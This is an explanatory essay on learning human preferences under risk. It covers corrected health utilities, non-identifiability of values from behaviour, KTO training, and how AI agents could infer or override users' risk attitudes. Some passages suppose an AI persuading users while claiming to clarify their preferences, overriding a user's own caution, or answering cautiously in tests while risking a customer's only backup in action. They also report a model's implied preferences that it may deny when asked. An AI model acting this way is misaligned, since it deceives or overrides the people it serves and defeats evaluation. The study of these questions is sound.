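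Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, explain how the correction works. People seem to take the certain option, life with back pain, as their starting point. If that life has a value of H, full health is a gain of 1 − H and death is a loss of H. The gamble is as good as the certain option when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

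w⁺(p) × (1 − H) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × H

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the probability weights for gains and losses, and λ is loss aversion. Solving for H gives

H = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, an 85% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.65, a 15% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.22, and λ is 2.25. H is then about 0.57. The table shows the effect on other answers.

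| Answer (p) | Value under expected utility | After correcting for loss aversion | After also correcting for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Corrections of this size could change which treatments a health service pays for. A drug that removes the back pain for $10,000 a year would cost about $67,000 per QALY if a year with the pain is valued at 0.85, and about $23,000 if it is valued at 0.57.

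### Does the correction work?

If the correction removes errors, different measurement methods should agree better afterwards. The 2001 experiment compared two methods, one in which people adjusted a probability, as in the standard gamble, and one in which they named a certainty equivalent. The correction removed the discrepancy between the results.

The 2005 experiment was a harder test. At the University of Murcia, 65 economics students valued two health states by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. The researchers compared all ten pairs of methods for both health states and for three lengths of life.

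| How the researchers interpreted the answers | Comparisons out of ten that differed significantly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 6 to 9 |
| Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates | 4 to 7 |
| Prospect theory, estimates fitted to these students | 1 to 4 |

The last row makes prospect theory look better than it should, because the researchers chose the fitted values to make the methods agree. Fitting alone doesn't explain the result, though, since expected utility did no better when they fitted a curve for the value of extra years. The borrowed estimates probably did worse because these students distorted probabilities less than Tversky and Kahneman's did. Two of the five methods compared one gamble with another, and the students' answers to these two were already roughly consistent under expected utility. The borrowed correction made the value from one of them much too high,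 apparently because it corrected for a bias the students barely had.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, instead measured the biases of the people whose answers they corrected. They used the standard gamble and the time trade-off, which asks how many years of full health are as good as a longer life in poorer health. The two methods gave significantly different values for three health states before the correction, but not after it. They write in a companion article, *The corrective approach*, that unresolved issues limit the use of corrected values in policy, but that policymakers should use these values once they are valid.

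Agreement between methods is encouraging, but two methods can agree on a wrong number. The corrected value also depends on a starting point that researchers can't observe. If the person with back pain takes death as the starting point, every outcome is a gain, and the corrected value is 0.65 instead of 0.57. Prospect theory, which the correction relies on, is also disputed. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* uses real payments to revisit the kind of choices that Tversky and Kahneman studied, and questions whether the evidence for the theory is as strong as its supporters claim.

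### Two explanations for the same price

Even a learner with the right general theory may be unable to tell a value from an error. Suppose someone values a gamble that pays $x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, at $p²x. They would pay up to $25 for a 50% chance of winning $100.

Suppose people value a chance p of winning x dollars as much as a sure p²x dollars. They may take chances at face value but care less about each extra dollar, with a utility of √x. The gamble's expected utility is then p√x, which is the utility of a sure p²x. Or they may value each dollar equally but underweight chances, with w(p) = p². The gamble is then worth p² × x, the same price. No gamble with a single prize can distinguish between these two explanations.

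An AI that regards probability weighting as an error needs to know which explanation is right. If the first is right, there is no error to correct, and the AI should pay up to $25 on the person's behalf. If the second is right, it should correct the weight of an even chance from 0.25 to 0.5 and pay up to $50. The difference is greater for unlikely prizes. For a 10% chance of $1,000, the AI would pay up to $10 under the first explanation and $100 under the second.

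A gamble with two prizes above zero, such as an even chance of $100 or $36, can settle the question. A person with square-root utility would pay up to $64, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, the square root of 64. If the person instead distorts the chances, prospect theory gives the better prize a weight of 0.25 and the worse one the remaining 0.75, so the person would pay up to 0.25 × $100 + 0.75 × $36 = $52.

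| Gamble | Person's price, square-root utility | AI's price after correction | Person's price, distorted chances | AI's price after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $100 or nothing | $25 | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| 10% chance of $1,000, otherwise nothing | $10 | $10 | $10 | $100 |
| Even chance of $100 or $36 | $64 | $64 | $52 | $68 |

With enough varied gambles, a learner could therefore estimate both the utility curve and the probability weights, but it would need fairly precise answers. If a person's price for the last gamble varied from day to day with a standard deviation of $10, a single answer would point to the wrong explanation about 27% of the time, and the average of nine independent answers would do so about 4% of the time.

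Observing choices over more gambles still wouldn't show whether the weighting is an error. Someone who gives the worse prize a weight of 0.75 may be misjudging the odds, or may know the odds and care especially about how badly things could go. Clatterbuck and colleagues would call the second an attitude to risk, like that of Kate, the cautious diner. An AI that "corrected" Kate would replace her attitude to risk with its designer's.

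### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is very general. They model a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how good it is, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including their biases. To separate this problem from the problem of limited data, they assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation.

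Any reward function at all fits this behaviour if the AI pairs it with a suitable planner. Consider a traveller who always pays extra for a flexible ticket. A sensible explanation might be that they want to arrive on time, dislike spending money and overestimate the chance of delays. But three odd explanations make exactly the same predictions:

- The traveller values doing precisely what they do, and is perfectly rational.
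- The traveller values nothing, and behaves this way automatically.
- The traveller values the opposite of everything they do, and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each odd explanation consists of that description plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the minimum length.

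The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish the sensible explanation from one in which the person wants the reverse and reasons in reverse, since adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program.

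The argument applies only to programming languages in which a few basic operations are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that sensible explanations are longer only as a conjecture. One well-chosen gamble resolves the ambiguity in the p²x example, but another gamble can't help here because the AI already knows how the person would respond to every gamble. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem either. Saying "I would rather have the $30" is also behaviour, and an AI that takes it as sincere is assuming something about how the speaker's words relate to their wishes.

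Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions that it can't get from observation alone. These are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. The correction to the standard gamble relies on one, that the curve of the utility function is part of what people value, while probability weighting and loss aversion are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. People must therefore share some normative assumptions, which researchers could try to identify and build in. For instance, a designer could safely assume that travellers don't want to miss their flights. It is harder to make such assumptions about attitudes to risk. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational response to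 Allais's bets, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

A possible constraint on the learner is resource rationality, the idea that many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and mental effort. For example, someone who can imagine only a few outcomes before choosing may do well to include the extreme ones, even though this gives those outcomes too much weight. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a learner that assumes resource rationality may avoid the problem that makes simplicity fail as a constraint. The learner would at least have a reason to reject the third explanation of the traveller's behaviour, since always finding the worst option takes as much thought as always finding the best.

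Resource rationality also implies that an AI should give more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. This may be reasonable for a choice someone has considered for a month, but response times are a poor measure of such thought. In the repeated kidney comparisons, people took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones, so an AI that trusted slow answers would have favoured the wrong ones. Resource rationality is itself a normative assumption, because it equates what people want with what they would choose if they could think for longer.

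### Learning the errors from data

Many learners, including those based on the Bradley–Terry model, treat people's errors as random. This assumption fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake. Suppose someone means to save each month but spends the money in nine months out of ten. A learner that treats all errors as random will infer that this person prefers spending, by a margin of ln 9 (about 2.2) in Bradley–Terry scores.

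Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman developed an alternative, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Their learner estimates specific biases, such as short-sighted planning or a pull towards immediate rewards, together with the person's preferences. It could explain the same record as a real wish to save combined with a weakness for spending. That explanation becomes more plausible if the person also signs up for automatic transfers to a savings account. But such a learner can only find biases that its designers have thought of.

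Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases as well as their goals. They simulated people with five kinds of planning error, had a learner infer each one's goals, and measured how much reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals. Overall, learners that estimated the errors did better than learners with a fixed assumption. Assuming either perfect rationality or some randomness worked badly when the assumption was wrong about whether the simulated people acted with any randomness.

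These learners still needed normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two that an earlier version of the work used: that people are close to rational apart from random errors, and that the learner could first study how people plan when it already knew their goals. Researchers can satisfy the second assumption in a simulation, or in a game where they announce the prizes. It is much harder to satisfy for someone's attitude to a risky operation, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

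Errors can even help a learner that understands them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a person can try for either of two rewards, one four times as large as the other, but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which they prefer. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. But a learner that didn't know the person was over-optimistic might mistake the optimism for a love of risk.

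No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, with various simulated biases, small mistakes in the model of the person did not lead to large mistakes about the reward, provided that certain conditions were likely to hold. A designer can't count on this, because a slightly wrong model is safe only if the mistake doesn't involve what counts as an error. In the p²x example, two models that make identical predictions for every single-prize gamble lead to prices of $25 and $50.

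All of these tests used simulated people whose true goals the researchers had chosen. With real people, researchers can check whether a model predicts a person's next choice, but they can't directly check whether it has separated values from errors correctly.

### Prospect theory inside a training method

Some developers use prospect theory to train language models without trying to remove errors from people's answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a model on responses that people have marked as good or bad. Unlike RLHF, it doesn't need a separate reward model or pairs of responses.

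For each response, the method calculates r, the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to write that response now than before this stage of training. It also estimates z₀, the average of r over the responses the model would now write. Training tries to maximise a "value", which for a good response is

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

For a bad response, r and z₀ swap places and λ_U replaces λ_D. Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and β controls how quickly the curve flattens. With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, raising r from z₀ to 10 above it increases the value of a good response from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising r by another 10 increases the value only to 0.88. This resembles prospect theory, where each extra dollar of a gain matters less. The table compares the two.

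| Feature | Gambles for money (1992) | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What the person has now | The model's average change since before training |
| Diminishing sensitivity | Gains and losses to the power 0.88 | Logistic curve, because the power caused numerical problems |
| Loss aversion | Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains | Good and bad responses count equally by default |
| Probability weighting | Small chances count for too much | None, because people don't see the model's probabilities |

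KTO therefore takes the general shape of the value function from money gambles but hardly any of the numbers. Ethayarajh and colleagues tuned the loss-aversion settings for benchmark performance and found that good responses should usually have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest giving bad responses more weight for tasks where avoiding harm matters more, such as preventing toxic text.

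In one experiment, they trained the same model with several settings. Counting bad responses twice as heavily as good ones, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, lowered the model's score from 52.6 to 30.5 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 53.5 to 47.0 on a mathematics test, but slightly raised its score on a programming test. With the default settings, the model beat one trained with DPO, a popular method that uses pairs of responses, on all four tests (53.5 against 40.0 in mathematics, for example).

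The curve's shape mattered, since replacing it with a straight line reduced the reasoning score to 6.1. But the reason may have little to do with how people feel about gains and losses. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a response whose label is very hard for the model to fit has almost no influence on training. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, which is useful when raters are as inconsistent as those in the previous section, but it may also cause the model to ignore difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

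The exact parameters from money gambles are hard to justify here. The quantity r measures a change in a model's probabilities, which no user experiences as winning or losing. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". *MR-Align* (2025) still used KTO to make reasoning models more accurate, but KTO's success is evidence for the training method, not for a theory of what users want.

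KTO and the health correction also treat loss aversion in opposite ways. Ethayarajh and colleagues aim to maximise value as people perceive it, so if users did feel bad responses more strongly than good ones, training would preserve that difference. Bleichrodt and colleagues would treat the same difference as a bias and remove it. Neither choice follows from the data, so a developer who combined the two ideas would have to choose between them.

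### Is there a true preference underneath?

A more radical objection is that people may have no true preferences underneath their errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat people's choices as true preferences distorted by mistakes. In their view, this approach models each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that produces biases. The inner agent has consistent preferences and the authority to say what is good for the person. The economists assume this agent is rational without giving a psychological account of how it thinks.

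On this view, the person who offers $25 for an even chance of $100 doesn't have a hidden price of $50. If they weight probabilities whenever they think about gambles, no process in their mind produced that figure. The AI's designer produced it by modeling the person's psychology without the weighting.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. They propose modelling a decision in three steps: people evaluate the options by several standards, weigh those standards against each other as far as they can, and then choose. A patient considering an operation might think about pain, independence and the risk of leaving young children without a parent. If the patient has no settled way of trading these off, an answer to a standard gamble will be more precise than the patient's values, even after it is corrected for error.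 A learner would do better to find out the patient's reasons, which may also apply to choices that no vignette covered.

*The econ within or the econ above* argues that purifying preferences does not require an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A purified preference could then be the one that best fits the person's other attitudes, even if no part of their mind computed it. Similarly, an editor can correct a contradiction in a novel without assuming that the author already had a consistent version in mind.

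This defence works best when most of a person's attitudes agree. The disease problem is harder, because some people's choices reverse with the wording. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that such cases force economists to choose between two principles. The first is that a person's true preferences don't depend on context, which means at least one of the choices was wrong and somebody has to overrule it. The second is that people's own choices always have authority, which means what is best for them depends on the wording.

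*One-step hypothetical preferences*, a proposal for AI systems that learn human values, treats such contradictions as data. An AI would estimate how a person would react to many short questions, including unfamiliar thought experiments, and would expect the reactions to vary with phrasing and timing. The AI could learn from the pattern of contradictions. For instance, someone whose answers change with every wording probably has a weaker view than someone who contradicts themselves only once. But the AI would still need a rule for turning the pattern into a decision.

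The best argument for correcting people's answers is that using them uncorrected also requires assumptions. Someone has to convert "0.85" into a value for back pain, and the usual formula assumes that the person has no loss aversion and weighs every probability exactly as stated. That assumption is probably further from the truth than a rough correction. A health service that avoids the correction because the correction is uncertain still has to decide whether to buy the drug, and will do so using a number that is probably too high.

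The argument is strongest for mistakes that people reject once they see them. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, for example, picked a pair of options that nobody chose when shown the combined odds. An AI can correct that mistake without assuming that people have an inner rational agent. Probability weighting may sometimes be a mistake of this kind. An AI could tell the person who offers $25 that 100 such gambles would pay about $5,000, and ask whether $25 still seems right for one of them. If they raise their price, the AI has some evidence that the original price was a mistake. If they understand the figures and keep to $25, the AI has little reason to spend $50 on their behalf.

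Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker take a similar view of their own formula. They recommend the corrected values when researchers can't hold interactive sessions to help people find and fix their biases. Such sessions are slow and expensive, and a persuasive AI might change people's preferences while claiming to clarify them. *One-step hypothetical preferences* keeps its questions short for that reason. Correcting answers with a formula avoids the risk of persuasion, but researchers don't learn whether the person agrees with the correction.

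## Can an AI agent take its attitude to risk from its user's choices?

An AI agent that books flights or manages savings has to take some attitude to risk, even if nobody knows how to separate its user's values from their mistakes. The user could describe that attitude in writing, or the agent could infer it from the user's past choices.

### Showing or telling

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared these two methods with 267 American adults. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with the odds, average payment and other summary figures shown on screen. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face similar lotteries on their behalf. Finally, they chose for themselves from 13 new pairs.

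For each person, the researchers set up two agents based on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. One received the person's first 13 choices, and the other received only the person's written instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in the new pairs. Participants had a reason to write clear instructions because they could win a bonus from one randomly selected lottery that either they or an agent had chosen.

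| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The choices were a slightly better guide than the instructions. Out of 13 new pairs, the agent given the choices got about 9.6 right and the agent given the instructions got about 9.2. An agent given no information about the person got about 8.5. Two choices between harder pairs were enough for an agent to match the score of the one given the instructions.

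People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters. The instructions Claude wrote from their choices averaged 1,546 characters and predicted choices about as well as the choices themselves did, but those OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote did no better than people's own.

### Who gained from showing their choices?

The choices were the better guide for 46% of people and the instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. The advantage of choices was greatest among people who often departed from expected utility theory in the way Allais described, or in the opposite direction. For people who did so at none of their four opportunities, Ellis and Huang's estimates imply success rates of 77% from instructions and 78% from choices. For people who did so at all four, the figures are 61% and 68%. A possible reason is that someone who follows expected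 utility theory needs to explain only how much they value each extra dollar, while someone who also distorts probabilities would have to explain that too.

People were poor at judging which method would be more accurate for them. Before making their final choices, they picked either an agent that acted on their earlier choices or one that acted on their instructions. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they were apparently trying to choose the better one.

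An agent with both kinds of information also has to decide what to do when they conflict. When they did, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two assistants could therefore treat the same user differently even if they had identical records.

Ellis and Huang call the lottery choices "revealed preferences" and the instructions "stated preferences", but both could affect what people earned, and the lotteries were themselves risk vignettes with modest prizes. The experiment therefore supports showing an agent examples over giving it instructions, but it doesn't compare vignettes with everyday conduct. The two sets of lotteries were also very similar. Two of the new pairs were old ones with the stakes multiplied by ten, five were slightly altered, and six followed the same patterns with different odds. Choices between lotteries predicted choices between similar lotteries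 less than half an hour later, but they might not predict which flight the person would book.

### Why not use hypothetical gambles?

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán advise developers not to calibrate agents on hypothetical gambles. They argue that people's answers vary with the method, the stakes and the context, and are a poor guide to real choices. An agent that fits a detailed model to such answers may learn the quirks of the test instead of the user's attitude to risk. They would rather use records of what people do, or people's descriptions of how willing they are to take risks in general.

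The large 2025 analysis of risk measures supports part of this advice, since it found that self-descriptions are much more reliable over time than choices between gambles. Ellis and Huang's results are less favourable to two other parts. Clatterbuck and colleagues expected machine learning to outperform any fixed theory of risk, but a standard formula with a single r for each person predicted 75% of the later choices, about the same as the language model. They also recommended written prompts as a way to use self-descriptions, but prompts were the weaker source in this experiment. Neither result resolves their main objection, that attitudes measured with gambles may not carry over to other decisions.

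### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues also question whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk. They distinguish between proxies and tools. A proxy, such as an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name, represents its user and should act as the user would, including in how it treats risk. A tool is supposed to get good results for the user, and its developers set or limit the risks it takes.

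Pension plans already work like tools, in that savers can choose between several mixes of assets, but experts leave out extremes such as holding only shares. In an example from the investment company Charles Schwab, $10,000 in a cautious mix would have grown to about $390,000 between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive mix would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%.

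The choice between a proxy and a tool depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious client discovers that an adviser secretly gambled with their retirement savings and won. The client has lost nothing if caution was only a means of protecting the money, but they have lost something despite the profit if they also value not having their savings put at risk. On the first view, a tool may take risks its user wouldn't, provided it gets better results, while on the second the agent should behave like a proxy.

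Developers could also combine the two roles. An agent might copy its user only within limits, since a self-driving car should not imitate someone who drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. It could also start from a default attitude to risk and adjust it slightly for each user. On balance, Clatterbuck and colleagues favour tools, partly because proxies need more precise measurements than the available methods can provide. They add that people don't usually expect a human adviser to share their attitude to risk, as long as the adviser is open about how decisions are made.

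### Sorting users into five classes

They propose starting with the general question about willingness to take risks, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The answer places the user in one of five broad classes, each with its own default behaviour.

| Answer | Class | When the user would arrive for an international flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extremely cautious | 6 hours early |
| 2–3 | More cautious than average | 4 hours early |
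| 4–6 | Average | 3 hours early |
| 7–8 | Bolder than average | 2 hours early |
| 9–10 | Extremely bold | 1 hour early |

The agent would then learn from the user's behaviour and feedback, but it would apply what it learned only in the same area of life. If a user kept choosing short layovers, the agent would choose more of them, but it would not take more risk with the user's pension.

Broad classes suit the evidence on the general question fairly well, but someone still has to decide that an answer of 3 means arriving four hours early. The boundaries between classes also matter, because a user who answers 6 one day and 7 the next would lose an hour of safety margin.

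Clatterbuck and colleagues say the scheme needs more research. In particular, some users might be happier with an agent from a different class. Users might not be able to find the right one themselves, given how poorly people chose between agents in the lottery experiment. But those participants had no record of how each agent had performed, and a tool's developer could provide one.

### One bet or a hundred

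Copying a user's caution can be a mistake even if the agent has measured it perfectly. In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a bet on a fair coin that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused to play once but would play 100 times. Many people would probably refuse the single bet too, because losses affect them more than gains.

If someone plays 100 times and wins k of them, their total in dollars is

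200k − 100(100 − k) = 300k − 10,000

They lose money overall only if they win 33 times or fewer, which happens about once in 2,300 attempts.

| Plays | Average gain | Chance of losing money overall | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% | $100 |
| 2 | $100 | 25% | $200 |
| 10 | $500 | 17% | $1,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | 0.04% | $10,000 |

An agent that makes many small decisions for one person is like someone who takes a bet 100 times. Suppose a shopper would pay $10 for a warranty against a 5% chance of a $100 repair. That may be reasonable for a single purchase. But if an agent copies the decision for 100 purchases, the warranties cost $1,000, while the repairs would have cost $500 on average and more than $1,000 only about 1% of the time.

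Samuelson thought the colleague was being inconsistent. Suppose someone would refuse one more play however much they had already won or lost. They would rather stop after 99 plays than after 100, after 98 than after 99, and so on down to none. Under expected utility theory, such a person should therefore refuse the whole series. But the argument doesn't apply to people who would refuse the first play but would accept one if they were already $5,000 ahead.

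The benefit of repetition also depends on the bets being largely independent and on the player being able to afford the losses along the way. If all 100 bets depended on the same toss, as investments partly do in a market crash, the player would be equally likely to win $20,000 or lose $10,000. A player who starts with $300 and has to stop when it runs out will go broke about 24% of the time. Starting with $1,000 reduces that chance to below 1%.

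When both conditions hold, an agent can respect its user's caution by applying it to the likely total. Even a very cautious person might accept a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money in return for an average gain of $5,000. A single lawsuit or major operation is different, because the user may never face another like it.

### Many users with one bet each

A decision that each user faces only once may be a repeated decision for the developer, because the same software makes it for every user. The philosopher Johanna Thoma discusses this difference in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. In one example, a rescue centre can send its team either to an accident where the team will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody.

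Thoma thinks a human coordinator can choose the certain rescue without being irrational or immoral. But a designer whose software makes 100 such decisions can save 150 people on average by always taking the risk, or exactly 100 by never taking it. The arithmetic is the same as in Samuelson's bet, since each risky rescue saves either two more people than the safe one or one fewer. The risky policy again has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of saving fewer than 100 people.

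In another example, a self-driving car can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Someone who especially wants to avoid killing two people might stay in the lane. But over 100,000 such situations, always staying in the lane would kill about 300 people, while always changing lanes would kill about 200. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for its designer or a regulator should minimise expected deaths, while one acting for an individual user should be able to act on that user's caution.

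The designer's view is harder to defend when the gains and losses belong to separate users. If 100 people each play Samuelson's bet once, the group gains $5,000 on average, but about 50 people lose $100 and get nothing from the others' winnings. A cautious user would have no reason to agree to this, because the designer's policy doesn't improve that user's own odds. Thoma also points out that reasonable people disagree about risk, which is an argument for letting users choose their own settings. Users may also feel responsible for what their agents do, even when they had no control over the design.

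Thoma doesn't think sharing responsibility between users and designers solves the problem. It seems unfair to blame designers for extra deaths caused by caution that users wanted, or to blame users for a gamble they would have refused. The case for overriding a user's caution seems strongest when the same person gets the benefits of many small bets, or when the agent's decisions endanger the public. It is weakest for a rare decision about the user's own health or savings.

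### Choosing for someone else

People often make risky decisions for others, so their behaviour might suggest a rule for AI agents. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found that, overall, people took about as much risk for others as for themselves (a standardised difference of 0.01).

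The result varied with the type of decision. People were more cautious for others in medical decisions (a difference of 0.27) and when the options involved losses (0.26). They took more risks for others in decisions about relationships (0.55), such as whether to ask someone out. There was no overall difference in decisions about money. However, the medical and relationship decisions were hypothetical, all the relationship studies used or adapted the same set of scenarios, and nearly all the financial studies involved small sums.

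An average difference near zero can also result from opposite changes that cancel out. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports that cautious people took more risk for strangers than for themselves, while bold people took less. Neither group did this for friends. How people learn about the risks may also matter. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves when they had learned the risks from experience, but not when they had read a description of them.

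If developers don't specify an attitude to risk, the agent will take one from its underlying language model. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even-chance gamble worth 10 tokens on average. Five were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.6 tokens for itself and 7.8 for a person, and Claude Opus 5 valued it at 9.1 and 8.0. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral in both cases. The tokens had no value in this part of the test, but the results suggest that a user could get a more or less cautious agent by switching models.

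An agent could default to the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule that someone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk they don't know should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. The rule reflects a common intuition, described in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, that it is worse to expose a cautious person to too much risk than to protect a bold person too much. But too much caution can be expensive. In the Schwab example, the cautious investor ended up with about $500,000 less than the aggressive one, and an agent that applied Buchak's rule separately to each small purchase would buy every warranty.

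### Do people want an agent to be more cautious than they are?

There is little direct evidence on this question. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios. Many wanted an AI to do much of the work while a human oversaw it, approved it or made the final decision. They were more willing to delegate when they trusted the AI or expected to save money, and less willing when they worried about losing personal fulfilment.

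The survey measured how much people wanted to delegate, which is different from how much risk they wanted an agent to take. Someone who insists on approving every purchase may want a cautious agent, or may not trust the agent to understand what they like.

How an agent asks for approval also affects which risks people accept. If it asks about one coin toss at a time, a user like Samuelson's colleague may refuse each one, even though they would have accepted all 100 together. The agent could instead ask the user to approve a policy, such as declining all warranties on items under $100, and show the likely yearly cost with and without the warranties. The user could also set a limit on total losses, and the agent would have to ask again once losses reached it.

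## Do an AI model's own answers to vignettes predict its actions?

Developers also put vignettes to AI models. To get a cautious agent, they might train a model on thousands of gambles, or test it on gambles before releasing it. In both cases they assume that the model will treat risk the same way when it carries out tasks. If they are wrong, a model could give a cautious answer to every vignette and then risk losing a customer's only backup to finish a task ten minutes sooner. This section is about how a model itself behaves, not how well it predicts its user's choices.

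### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a ceramic coffee mug, receiving $5,000 and physicists discovering a new particle. Models had to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

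They then fitted a utility to each outcome, assuming that it varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This works much like the Bradley–Terry formula, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the better outcome wins 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it wins 69% of the time.

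The fitted utilities matched the choices of more capable models more closely. The largest models chose in cycles (x over y, y over z, and z over x) in under 1% of triples, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. More capable models also came closer to expected utility theory, in that the utility they gave to a lottery such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" was closer to the average of the two prizes' utilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

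Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have real value systems, some of them alarming. GPT-4o's utilities implied giving up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly. A model's answers can therefore conflict depending on how it is questioned, even before they are compared with its actions.

A common objection is that the forced choice creates some of the coherence, because a model with no ranking of two outcomes still has to pick one. Swapping the order of the options makes the answers of a model that always picks "A" average out to 50%, but it can't distinguish indifference from having no view. A superficial rule, such as always choosing the more cheerful description, could also explain why cycles are so rare, which random answers can't. There is little reason to expect such a rule to govern an agent's actions.

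A model may also give steady answers about lotteries simply because it calculates the average payoff correctly, which gives the same result however the question is worded. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 20 tokens rose from 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.5 for GPT-5.6, close to the average payoff of 10. Older models came closer to the average when the prompt made the calculation easier, for example by asking them to reason first.

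A model that answers consistently about one gamble may also still treat risk differently at other stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers hardly changed across dozens of rewordings of the token gamble. But when Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million, the discount it applied to a gamble's average payoff rose from zero to about 8%. Claude Sonnet 5's discount rose from 10% to 24%, so it would have accepted a certain payment of about $7.6 million in place of a gamble worth $10 million on average. All these payoffs were hypothetical, whereas Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious only when large prizes were real.

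### When models can answer "it depends"

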